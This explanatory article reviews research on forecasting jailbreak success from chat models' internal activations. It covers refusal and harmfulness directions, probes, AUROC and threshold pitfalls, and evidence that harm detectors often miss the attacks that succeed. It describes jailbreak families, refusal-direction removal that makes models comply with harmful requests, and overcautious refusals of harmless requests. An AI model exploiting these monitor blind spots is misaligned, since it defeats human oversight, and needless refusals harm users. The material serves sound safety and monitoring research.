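# Predicting jailbreak success and harmful compliance from a model's activations before it answers

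## What is being predicted, and what can be read before the model answers?

Chat models are language models trained to answer users' requests but refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. These refusals are unreliable, and people have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. Developers therefore add monitors, most of which are classifiers that take the text of the user's prompt or the model's answer as input. A newer kind uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, after it has processed the prompt but before it produces the first word of its answer. These activations can often be used to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones accurately, but predicting whether the model will comply is a separate and harder problem.

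### From the prompt to the first word

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers on different runs.

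The model first processes the prompt in a run called the prefill. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes this run as passing all the prompt's tokens through every layer in parallel before the first output token appears. Each later run adds a single token. A reading taken "before the model answers" is taken during the prefill, and it requires little extra computation because the model has to compute these activations anyway.

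During a run the model keeps a running state for each token, a vector of several thousand numbers in models of the size that most of this research uses. This state is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the state of the token at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and that vector is what "activation" means from here on. It begins as a fixed vector that the model looks up for each token. Every layer then adds to it twice:

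$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, but not later ones. The MLP, a small neural network, works on one token's state at a time. So the activation at the third word of a prompt can reflect only the first three words, while the activation at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model turns the state at the last position into probabilities for the first word of its answer.

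A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 1,600 activations, and anyone who wants a single reading has to choose among them. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) is a typical recent case. It takes one token and one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, because simple classifiers separate malicious from benign prompts best at around that depth. (These are open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines. A commercial service returns only text.)

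The last token of the prompt is usually not the user's last word, which complicates the choice of which token to read. A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a template inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking. Most templates end with tokens that open the assistant's turn, because without them the model might continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Arditi and colleagues call everything the template adds after the request the post-instruction tokens. In Llama 2 these tokens only close the user's message, whereas in Llama 3 they also name the assistant as the next speaker.

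The template tokens after the user's message are the same whatever the user asked, but their activations differ because attention carries information about the request into them. Researchers usually look at the last word of the user's message for the harmfulness of the request, and at the template tokens for signs that the model will refuse.

One crude forecast uses only the model's output probabilities and no inner layer. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, so Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities that the model gives, at the last prompt token, to the tokens that typically begin a refusal, then take the log-odds of the sum. If those tokens have a total probability of 0.9, the result is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. It is zero at 0.5 and negative below that. This method takes little compute and works well as a filter, but it covers only the first word of an answer that may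 be several hundred words long.

### Refusal, harmful compliance and jailbreaks

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Harmful compliance means that the model produces the harmful content requested. Arditi and colleagues had to score the two separately because one is not simply the absence of the other. They count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Their safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text.

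An answer can be harmless without being a refusal, and it can be harmful even if it starts with one. In experiments on models whose refusals researchers had suppressed, one model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. Another said it could not help with a break-in and then outlined one. A method that predicts refusal well therefore may not predict harmful compliance well. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers count as harmful compliance, and different judges sometimes label the same answer differently.

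Many jailbreaks consist of a harmful request and a wrapper, the text an attacker puts around the request to get it answered. For example, in *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tests the same harmful requests plain and inside ready-made templates, so only the wrapper changes. Other attacks rewrite the request itself, by translating it or making it more persuasive. For these, "wrapper" loosely means whatever the attack has altered.

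An attack family is a group of jailbreaks built by the same method. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve. Two append strings of characters that a search procedure has optimised, and one translates the request into Zulu. Others evolve templates automatically, split the request into innocuous parts, or have a second language model refine the prompt over several rounds. Three use persuasive paraphrases and differ only in which model wrote them. The rest are a mixed benchmark collection and jailbreaks that circulate among users.

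Most jailbreaks fail, but the failure rate depends heavily on the model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the same set of prompts on five open-weight models. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attack prompts counted as successful, using the automatic judge from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for such attacks. On Llama-3.2-3B the median method succeeded 2% of the time and the best one 14%. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 4% and 40%. On Ministral-8B, a model with much weaker safety training, they were 26% and more than 90%.

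### Intent, wrapper and outcome

Results like these make it useful to distinguish three quantities that the literature often treats as the same. The notation follows *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which formalises it to compare plain and wrapped versions of the same requests.

- **H**, harmful intent, is 1 if the underlying request asks for something harmful.
- **W** is 1 if the prompt contains a jailbreak wrapper.
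- **Y** is 1 if a named model, run with a given decoding setting, produces an answer that a given judge counts as harmful.

The prompt alone determines H and W, but the same prompt may get a different Y if the model changes, the judge changes, or sampling replaces greedy decoding. A jailbreak with H = W = 1 is effective if Y = 1 and ineffective if Y = 0.

It is easy to mistake a detector of one quantity for a detector of another. For example, a request for a soup recipe inside an elaborate role play has W = 1 and H = 0. A detector trained to tell jailbreaks from ordinary questions may flag this prompt, because it could do well in training just by recognising wrappers. A detector trained on plain harmful and harmless requests should not flag it. Neither detector was trained with any information about Y.

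Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector of harmful intent gives either a high or a low reading. It gives a high reading to 2 of 100 harmless prompts and to 80 of 100 wrapped harmful ones. The model complies with 20 of the harmful ones, divided like this:

| Reading | Model complies (Y = 1) | Model does not comply (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Low | 15 | 5 | 20 |

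This reading detects H fairly well, finding four fifths of the harmful requests with very few false alarms. But it predicts Y in the wrong direction, since the model complies with 6% of the requests that have a high reading and 75% of those with a low one.

Performance on H fixes only the table's row totals, 80 and 20, and leaves open how each row divides between compliance and refusal. All 20 successes could be in the top row without changing the detector's score on H. The true split can be found only from the model's actual answers. This matters for monitoring because, as Karne (2026) points out in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway adds nothing.

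### Probes and projections

There are two common ways to turn an activation, several thousand numbers long, into a single score.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a model that itself stays unchanged. The simplest and most widely used is the linear probe, which Kirch and colleagues apply to the activation at the final prompt token:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

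Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* as close as possible to the training prompts' labels, which are 1 or 0. For example, if an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and training has produced w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the probe's estimated chance of a positive label is about 73%.

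A projection needs no training of this kind. It is the dot product of an activation with a direction in activation space that has been scaled to length 1. For example, the direction (3, 4) has length 5, so it scales to (0.6, 0.8), and the projection of h = (2, 1) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The activation (1.2, 1.6) has the same projection, because any component at right angles to the direction adds nothing to the dot product. Researchers mostly use two directions. One is the refusal direction, which makes a model refuse more when added to the activations and less when removed. The other is the harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests at the user's last word.

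What a probe predicts depends on its training labels, which don't appear in its formula. Tehabsim and colleagues train a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, so it detects H. Kirch and colleagues train theirs on whether each jailbreak succeeded, so it forecasts Y for one model and one judge. The phrase "a probe on the model's activations" could describe either, so it helps to check which labels were used.

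A probe has thousands of weights and often only a few thousand training prompts, so it can fit chance patterns in its training data. To limit this, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, and they always test on prompts that were not in the training set. The choice of test prompts affects what the result shows. Kirch and colleagues first split their data at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, with every attack method in both sets. A good result on this split means the probe works on new examples of attack methods it was trained on.

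The harder check is a held-out family test, in which the researcher trains the probe on all attack families but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each family. Kirch and colleagues did this with their ten most successful attack methods. The test is much closer to the situation of a developer facing a jailbreak that nobody had thought of when the probe was trained. *Prompted to Discriminate* uses a similar design but leaves out one of thirteen benchmark data sets at a time. That tests whether a probe works on data from a new source, though the left-out set may still contain familiar kinds of attack.

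### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can mislead when jailbreaks rarely succeed. At a success rate of 4%, the median for Llama-3.1-8B, predicting that every jailbreak will fail is right 96% of the time. Kirch and colleagues avoid this problem by balancing their data so that half the prompts are successful jailbreaks, which puts the accuracy of blind guessing at 50%.

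A probe with high balanced accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms in real use if few attacks succeed. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of successful attacks and 80% of failed ones, and 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed. It flags 32 of the successes and 192 of the 960 failures, so only one in seven flagged attacks succeeds.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem of rarity by measuring only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as one half. Suppose two jailbreaks succeeded, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three failed, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a success and a failure, the success scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that positives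 tend to score lower than negatives.

An AUROC means little unless the reader knows what the positives and negatives are. Harmful-intent AUROC compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, while outcome AUROC excludes harmless prompts and compares successful attacks with failed ones. The invented detector in the table above has a harmful-intent AUROC of 0.89 and an outcome AUROC of 0.16, from the same readings on the same harmful prompts.

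A working monitor also needs a threshold, a score above which it raises an alarm. To set it, the developer usually decides what share of harmless prompts the monitor may wrongly flag, say 5%, scores a calibration set of 200 harmless prompts, and places the threshold so that ten of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues set out this procedure formally. The share of harmless prompts flagged is the false-positive rate, and the share of attacks flagged is the detection rate, which they compute separately for each attack family. They use false-positive limits of 5% and 1%. The stricter limit matters because most traffic on a real service is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

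A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate when few false positives are allowed. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless prompts and 100 attacks from one family, and five of the harmless prompts score above every attack while the other 95 score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.95. If the monitor may flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, it catches every attack. If it may flag at most 1%, the threshold must be above four of the five high-scoring harmless prompts, and therefore above every attack, so the monitor catches none.

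Even a good detection rate doesn't measure the model's answers. Tehabsim and colleagues say that their rates count attack prompts flagged, not harmful outputs prevented. They also checked by hand the automatic labels that might have linked flagged prompts to harmful outputs, and found that the labels did not reliably indicate usable harm.

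## How are refusal and harmfulness directions found, and are they the same thing?

Researchers find both directions with the same calculation. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The only difference is the token position, since they use activations from the template tokens for refusal and from the request's last token for harmfulness. If the two positions carry different information, measures of harmfulness and of the coming refusal will fail on different jailbreaks.

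### Subtracting two averages

The method is called difference-in-means. Researchers had already used it to find directions for other concepts, such as truth, when Arditi and colleagues applied it to refusal in 2024. Their version is still the usual starting point. They took 128 harmful instructions from existing safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They ran a model on each prompt and recorded its activation at every layer and every post-instruction token. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the calculation is

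$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful } t} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{harmless } t} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \hat{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{\mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}}{\lVert \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)} \rVert}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average, such as the chat format, and keeps whatever differs. That includes accidental differences, for instance if the harmful prompts happen to be shorter. A new prompt's score is its projection onto this direction, $\hat{r} \cdot x$, at the same layer and position.

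Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the harmful prompts averaged (6, 3) and the harmless ones (3, −1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Projected onto this direction, the harmful average scores 6.0 and the harmless average scores 1.0. A new prompt with activation (4, 1) scores 3.2, below the midpoint of 3.5, so a simple classifier would label it harmless.

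The directions need little data. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), directions computed from 100 small random subsets of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with a fixed reference direction. (The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

Choosing the layer and position takes more work, because every combination gives a candidate direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which follows the same recipe, has 16 layers and 7 post-instruction positions, so 112 candidates per model. Arditi and colleagues chose among theirs by intervening on the model, with 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. For each candidate they measured three things:

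- how far refusal of harmful prompts fell when they removed the direction from the activations
- how far refusal of harmless prompts rose when they added it
- how much removing it disturbed the model's output on harmless prompts

They kept the candidate whose removal lowered refusal most, provided that adding it made the model lean towards refusing and removing it barely changed the model's responses to harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might only represent the first word of a stock refusal, such as "I", rather than something more general.

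The selected direction came from the last prompt token in nine of their 13 models. It came from the fifth-to-last token in the two Llama 3 models and Yi 6B, and from the second-to-last in Gemma 2B. The best layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model (Llama-2 70B) to more than three quarters (Qwen 72B). Some later work skips the search. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, always reads the last token, and chooses three layers in advance at set fractions of the model's depth.

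### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and give answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. Adding the direction made them refuse 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

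The size of the effect varied by model. Adding the direction to the activations on the 32 harmless validation prompts raised the average log-odds of a refusal opening to 7.7 (near certainty) in Llama-3 8B, but only to 0.13 (about 53%) in Llama-3 70B.

These results show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal, but not that a prompt's projection onto it predicts how the model will respond. Removing the direction erases that component at every layer and token, and adding it shifts activations by the full difference between the two averages. A predictor has to rely on the much smaller differences among prompts whose activations haven't been altered, and those may predict refusal poorly even though the large interventions change it.

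The data also left almost nothing to forecast, because Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test sets with the log-odds measure. They dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. That makes sense for an experiment on removing refusals, which needs prompts that the model refuses, but it also excludes the harmful requests that the model answers, which a forecaster most needs to study.

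*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the direction was selected by intervention, not by how well it correlates with behaviour. Intervention is the stricter standard for a claim about mechanism, but it may pick the wrong layer for prediction, because the layer where intervening has the most effect need not be the one where readings best separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

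Even with the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B's compliance with harmful requests depended on its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). It complied with 22.6% of 159 HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, according to the benchmark's own classifier. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without it.

One of their experiments comes closer to predicting whether a jailbreak will work. They found a single optimised suffix that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. They then took 128 requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with the random suffix. With the working suffix, the alignment fell to about the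 level of harmless prompts. The attention heads that normally write most to the refusal direction attended less to the request and more to the suffix. In this case, alignment with the refusal direction did distinguish a suffix that worked from one that didn't, but the experiment covered only one small model and one suffix that the researchers had chosen because it worked.

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional description and allow that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". They also noted a discrepancy with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who had found that optimised suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Under the same kind of attack, activation along the refusal direction dropped sharply. Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal would explain the difference.

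### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the prompt omitted the chat template's post-instruction tokens. Refusal therefore seems to form at least partly at those tokens. The researchers then compared the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the full request at both positions.

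Ordinary data can't show which of the two reflects harm and which reflects refusal, because well-trained models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected exceptions (harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused), all without jailbreak wrappers. They then checked whether each exception lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

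| Exception | Nearer cluster at the request's last token | Nearer cluster at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, activations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the prompt they group by whether the model goes on to refuse or comply. The request's last token was the only position tested where, in every model, both harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused grouped by harmfulness.

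The forum post accompanying *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to the paper's interpretation. The activations at the end of the prompt might also group by harm, with the model misjudging some requests. It would then accept a harmful request because it registered the request as harmless, and the clusters would look the same. Clustering can't rule this out, so the paper uses interventions.

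They defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the request's last token. Adding it to the activations of harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. Adding the refusal direction also causes refusals, so this result alone doesn't show that the two directions differ. The harmfulness direction could make the model judge a request harmful and therefore refuse it, while the refusal direction could trigger the refusal directly.

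### The reply inversion test

To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues built a task in which registering harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After the request they append a question: could this prompt cause harm? The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request should now get a word of agreement, and a harmless one a word that resembles a refusal. (One sentence on their project page has these the wrong way round, but the figure caption and their conference slides agree with the version here.) The slides by Zhao and colleagues set out what steering did:

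| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" (direction added) |

The harmful row is the stronger evidence that the refusal direction does not carry harmfulness. If it did, adding it to a request that the model already represents as harmful should have reinforced "Certainly". Instead the answer changed to "No", which literally means that the request could not cause harm. The harmless row is weaker evidence because "No" was already the right answer and is also the kind of word that the refusal direction promotes. The push towards "No" could therefore hide a change in how harmful the model represents the request to be.

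A reader of the forum post also questioned the result. In the earlier steering figure, "refusal rate" meant the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase, but in the reply inversion figure it seemed to mean the share of replies saying "No". The reader argued that refusing means declining to answer, and "No" is an answer. To the reader, the refusal direction therefore seemed to have failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

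A reply on the paper's behalf confirmed that the figure shows the rate of "No" answers. According to the reply, the refusal direction is shallower than a decision to decline and pushes the model towards words that mean refusal in context. Without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", steering would produce a mixture of replies that decline and replies that still say "No".

The reader's objection to the label is reasonable, and the reply partly concedes it. The test supports the claim that the two directions do different things and that the refusal direction largely affects the words of the model's answer. It does not show whether models have any separate representation of declining a request.

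Later attempts to repeat the steering have had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used stricter controls, matching the length of the steering vectors and comparing them with a random direction. In one model, the harm direction then flipped none of the replies and pushed them towards "safe", so the remaining causal evidence came from a Qwen model. The correlational finding held up better. In GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, the average harm readings of harmful and harmless prompts were 5 standard deviations apart.

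### Jailbreaks that lower one score and leave the other

Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts for both harmfulness and refusal. Each score measures how much closer a prompt's activation lies to the cluster of refused harmful requests than to the cluster of accepted harmless ones. The harmfulness score uses the activation at the request's last token, and the refusal score uses the activation at the prompt's last token. Jailbreaks had negative refusal scores overall, meaning their activations were closer to those of accepted requests, but some kinds still had high harmfulness scores. Those attacks seem to work by suppressing the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

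"Some" is an important qualification, and their slides leave it out, stating simply that models identify jailbreaks as harmful and decide not to refuse. More recent evidence favours the cautious version. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, a paper about a training method that ties the two directions together, extracted both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They then projected successful jailbreaks of three kinds onto them at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B:

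- A role-play persona left the harmfulness projection high and suppressed the refusal projection, the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe.
- Requests reworded over several rounds by a second language model did the opposite. Their harmfulness projection was negative, lower than for ordinary harmless prompts, while their refusal projection was raised.
- Requests disguised as code scored low on both and sat among the harmless prompts.

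The reworded requests are hard to fit into any simple account, including the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, because they succeeded even though the refusal reading pointed towards refusal. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the persona and reworded requests had moderate to high projections on both the refusal and harmfulness directions, so neither reading would have given much warning that the model was about to comply. Chua and colleagues found that harm often registers once the model is writing its answer, but that is too late to predict compliance before the answer starts.

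*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* observes that an attack may leave the model's representation of harm intact and break only its link to refusal, or may degrade the representation itself. In the first case developers should repair the link, and in the second they need more or better safety training data. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, because the model complies in both. The researchers tried to tell them apart for encoded prompts with a probe trained on other data, but withdrew the result as unsound.

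Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness score into a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by the cluster its activation at the end of the request falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

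That is a large gap, and persuasive rewording is hard for text classifiers. But the test included only persuasion prompts that had succeeded. Of these, 75% register as harmful, and there is no matching figure for failed prompts. If failed prompts register as harmful just as often, the score can't predict which prompts will succeed.

When they fine-tuned models until the models accepted harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal barely changed. This makes the signal useful for detecting harmful requests but a poor predictor of compliance, because it would be about the same in the original model, which refuses, and the fine-tuned one, which complies.

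### How far apart are the directions?

Researchers usually compare the refusal and harmfulness directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 for Llama 2, an angle of roughly 84 degrees, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS.

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth, so a single cosine per model leaves out much of the variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Chua and colleagues found that the cosine peaks around layer 12, where the two directions nearly align, and drops in layers 20 to 28, where they are furthest apart. Qwen-2.5-7B has no such peak in the middle layers. Its cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with a modest bump at layers 13 to 19 and a sharper rise at layer 28. In Llama-3.1-8B, projections onto the two directions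 are therefore largely the same measurement at layer 12 and nearly separate measurements at layer 27.

The paper extends the comparison to Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, making five model families in all. During the answer, the harmfulness and refusal directions separated in every family. At the prompt, which is what matters for a forecast, separation was cleanest in Llama and Gemma, while the directions were most entangled in Mistral and Qwen. The description of Qwen as entangled is hard to reconcile with the low cosines the paper reports for it. The comparison also uses one layer per model, chosen by a formula that favors layers where the two directions are far apart, so some separation is expected at those layers.

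A small cosine between two directions doesn't prove that the mechanisms behind them are independent. Wollschläger et al. (2025) show in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that changing a model along one direction can still affect what happens along a perpendicular one, because later layers combine them non-linearly. They also find several directions that control refusal independently, so "the" refusal direction may be one of several. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), pushing Qwen2.5 and Mistral along a harm-recognition direction shifted how they interpreted ambiguous prompts, and more than 93% of the shifted cases ended in refusal. Recognizing harm normally leads to refusal, even if the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Yet in a stress test without the attention components that carry the refusal signal, even a very strong push along the recognition direction produced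 no extra refusals.

Another objection is that the separation comes mostly from refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on harmful and harmless requests, each with alarming or neutral wording, using 120 prompts per combination and a word list and labels fixed in advance. The model refused every harmful request regardless of wording, and a harm probe scored the neutrally worded ones at 0.98. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words, compared with 8% of the other harmless requests, although the probe gave the alarming ones a low average score of 0.23. On this evidence, refusal mostly follows harm, and the two differ mainly when alarming words trigger a needless refusal. The paper concludes that such refusals had exaggerated the gap between the directions in an earlier measurement on XSTest,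 a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing directions built from different pairs of groups, all read at one layer and at the second-to-last prompt token. Its reference is the usual refusal direction, which separates refused harmful requests from accepted harmless ones. The direction separating refused from accepted harmful requests had a cosine of 0.68 with this reference, about as high as a fresh estimate of the usual direction (0.70). For harmless requests, the direction separating refused from accepted had a cosine of only 0.39. Refusing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one therefore seem to be partly different processes inside the model, and the usual refusal direction mostly captures refusal of harmful requests.

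So some of the evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts comes from harmless requests that models refuse, and these cases may instead reflect a second kind of refusal. This objection is weaker against the jailbreak results, where models answer harmful requests even though the harmfulness score stays high. The wording test included no such cases, because it used a single small model that refused every harmful prompt.

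Refusal and harmfulness also differ when researchers build a direction from attack outcomes. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studies attacks spread over several messages. It compares harmfulness directions, taken from the request's tokens, with success directions, which separate successful attacks from failed ones and are taken from the template tokens. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was low across layers. The harmfulness directions had higher AUROCs in most settings and were more similar to one another than the success directions were.

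## Does a harmfulness score forecast which jailbreaks succeed?

A score that accurately detects harmful intent may not predict which jailbreaks succeed, so Luo and colleagues compared one such score with models' actual answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones.

### The same goals, plain and wrapped

The experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, each written once as a plain request and once inside a jailbreak wrapper, for 400 prompts in total. The wrappers came from five families: fictional role play, a claim of authority, a simulated assistant without safety filters, an instruction to continue from a compliant opening, and a research pretext. Each family wrapped 20 harmful and 20 harmless goals in the same text, so the wrapper does not reveal whether the goal is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered every prompt with greedy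 decoding, and Llama Guard 3 judged which answers were harmful.

The score uses attention weights, not residual-stream activations. An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another in one attention head. Luo and colleagues inserted three learned vectors next to the system prompt and recorded how strongly the prompt's last token attended to them in 20 selected heads (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024). A jailbreak wrapper changes the user's text, which also changes where most attention-based detectors take their readings. The inserted vectors stay in one place, so a plain prompt and its wrapped version give comparable readings. A classifier made of decision trees then turns the readings into a score between 0 and 1.

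Luo and colleagues trained the score on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety data set, labelled only for harmful intent. On other BeaverTails prompts, the score detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.985. They then froze it and ran it on the 400 new prompts. They generated the answers without the inserted vectors, so the measurement could not affect the outcomes.

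| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals that got a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Harmful-intent AUROC | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Outcome AUROC | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping lowered the average score by about 0.22 for harmful goals and raised it by about 0.03 for harmless ones, as calculated from an average fall of 0.094 across all goals and a difference of 0.257 between the two effects. The wrappers therefore made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests and made those requests harder to tell from harmless ones.

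The bottom row of the table matters most for forecasting. Among the wrapped prompts, the successful attack had a higher harmfulness score than the failed one in only 22% of pairs (95% interval 10.9% to 34.3%).

### Checking for simpler explanations

Wrappers can't be the whole cause, because the plain requests show the same reversal. Their outcome AUROC is 0.128. That estimate is based on only five successes and has a wide interval (0.025 to 0.259), but the entire interval is well below 0.5.

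Another possibility is that the score picks out goals that Llama would have answered anyway. Luo and colleagues removed the five goals that had succeeded without a wrapper. Of the remaining 95, 23 succeeded with a wrapper, and the successes scored lower than the failures in about three quarters of pairs of one success and one failure (outcome AUROC 0.254).

The wrapper family matters more. Three of the five families produced only two successes each, so the other two supplied 21 of the 27. If those two families also lowered the score, the AUROC could fall below 0.5 even if the score couldn't separate successes from failures within any family. Luo and colleagues therefore subtracted each family's average, which raised the outcome AUROC from 0.220 to 0.333 (0.236 to 0.444). Part of the original reversal therefore reflects which wrapper an attack used, but a weaker reversal remains within families.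 The within-family estimate is less precise because only 15% of the pairs compare two attacks from the same family. Successful attacks had a lower average score than failed ones in all five families, although the gap was only 0.03 in one.

The change from a goal's plain score to its wrapped score was a poor predictor of the 23 new successes (AUROC 0.421). The level of the wrapped score predicted them better, which is convenient for a forecaster, who normally has only the wrapped prompt.

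A wrapper also makes the prompt longer, which spreads the last token's attention over more text. When Luo and colleagues added wrappers, attention to the system prompt's region fell from 0.383 to 0.225 of the total. They retrained the classifier on readings divided by that total, and the AUROC for predicting outcomes was still inverse, at 0.351. This correction weakened the result more than any other correction did, but prompt length explained only about 4% of the variation in scores.

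Finally, the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt in case the greedy answers were unrepresentative. The outcome AUROC was between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they combined the five answers into one label.

### Other readings from the same model

The reversal might occur only with the inserted vectors, so Luo and colleagues ran several other detectors on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless wrapped prompts. They trained each internal detector on BeaverTails, again using labels for harmful intent.

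| Reading | Harmful-intent AUROC (wrapped) | Outcome AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to learned vectors | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to inserted rare tokens | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention at the same place, nothing inserted | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the whole system prompt | 0.828 | 0.145 |
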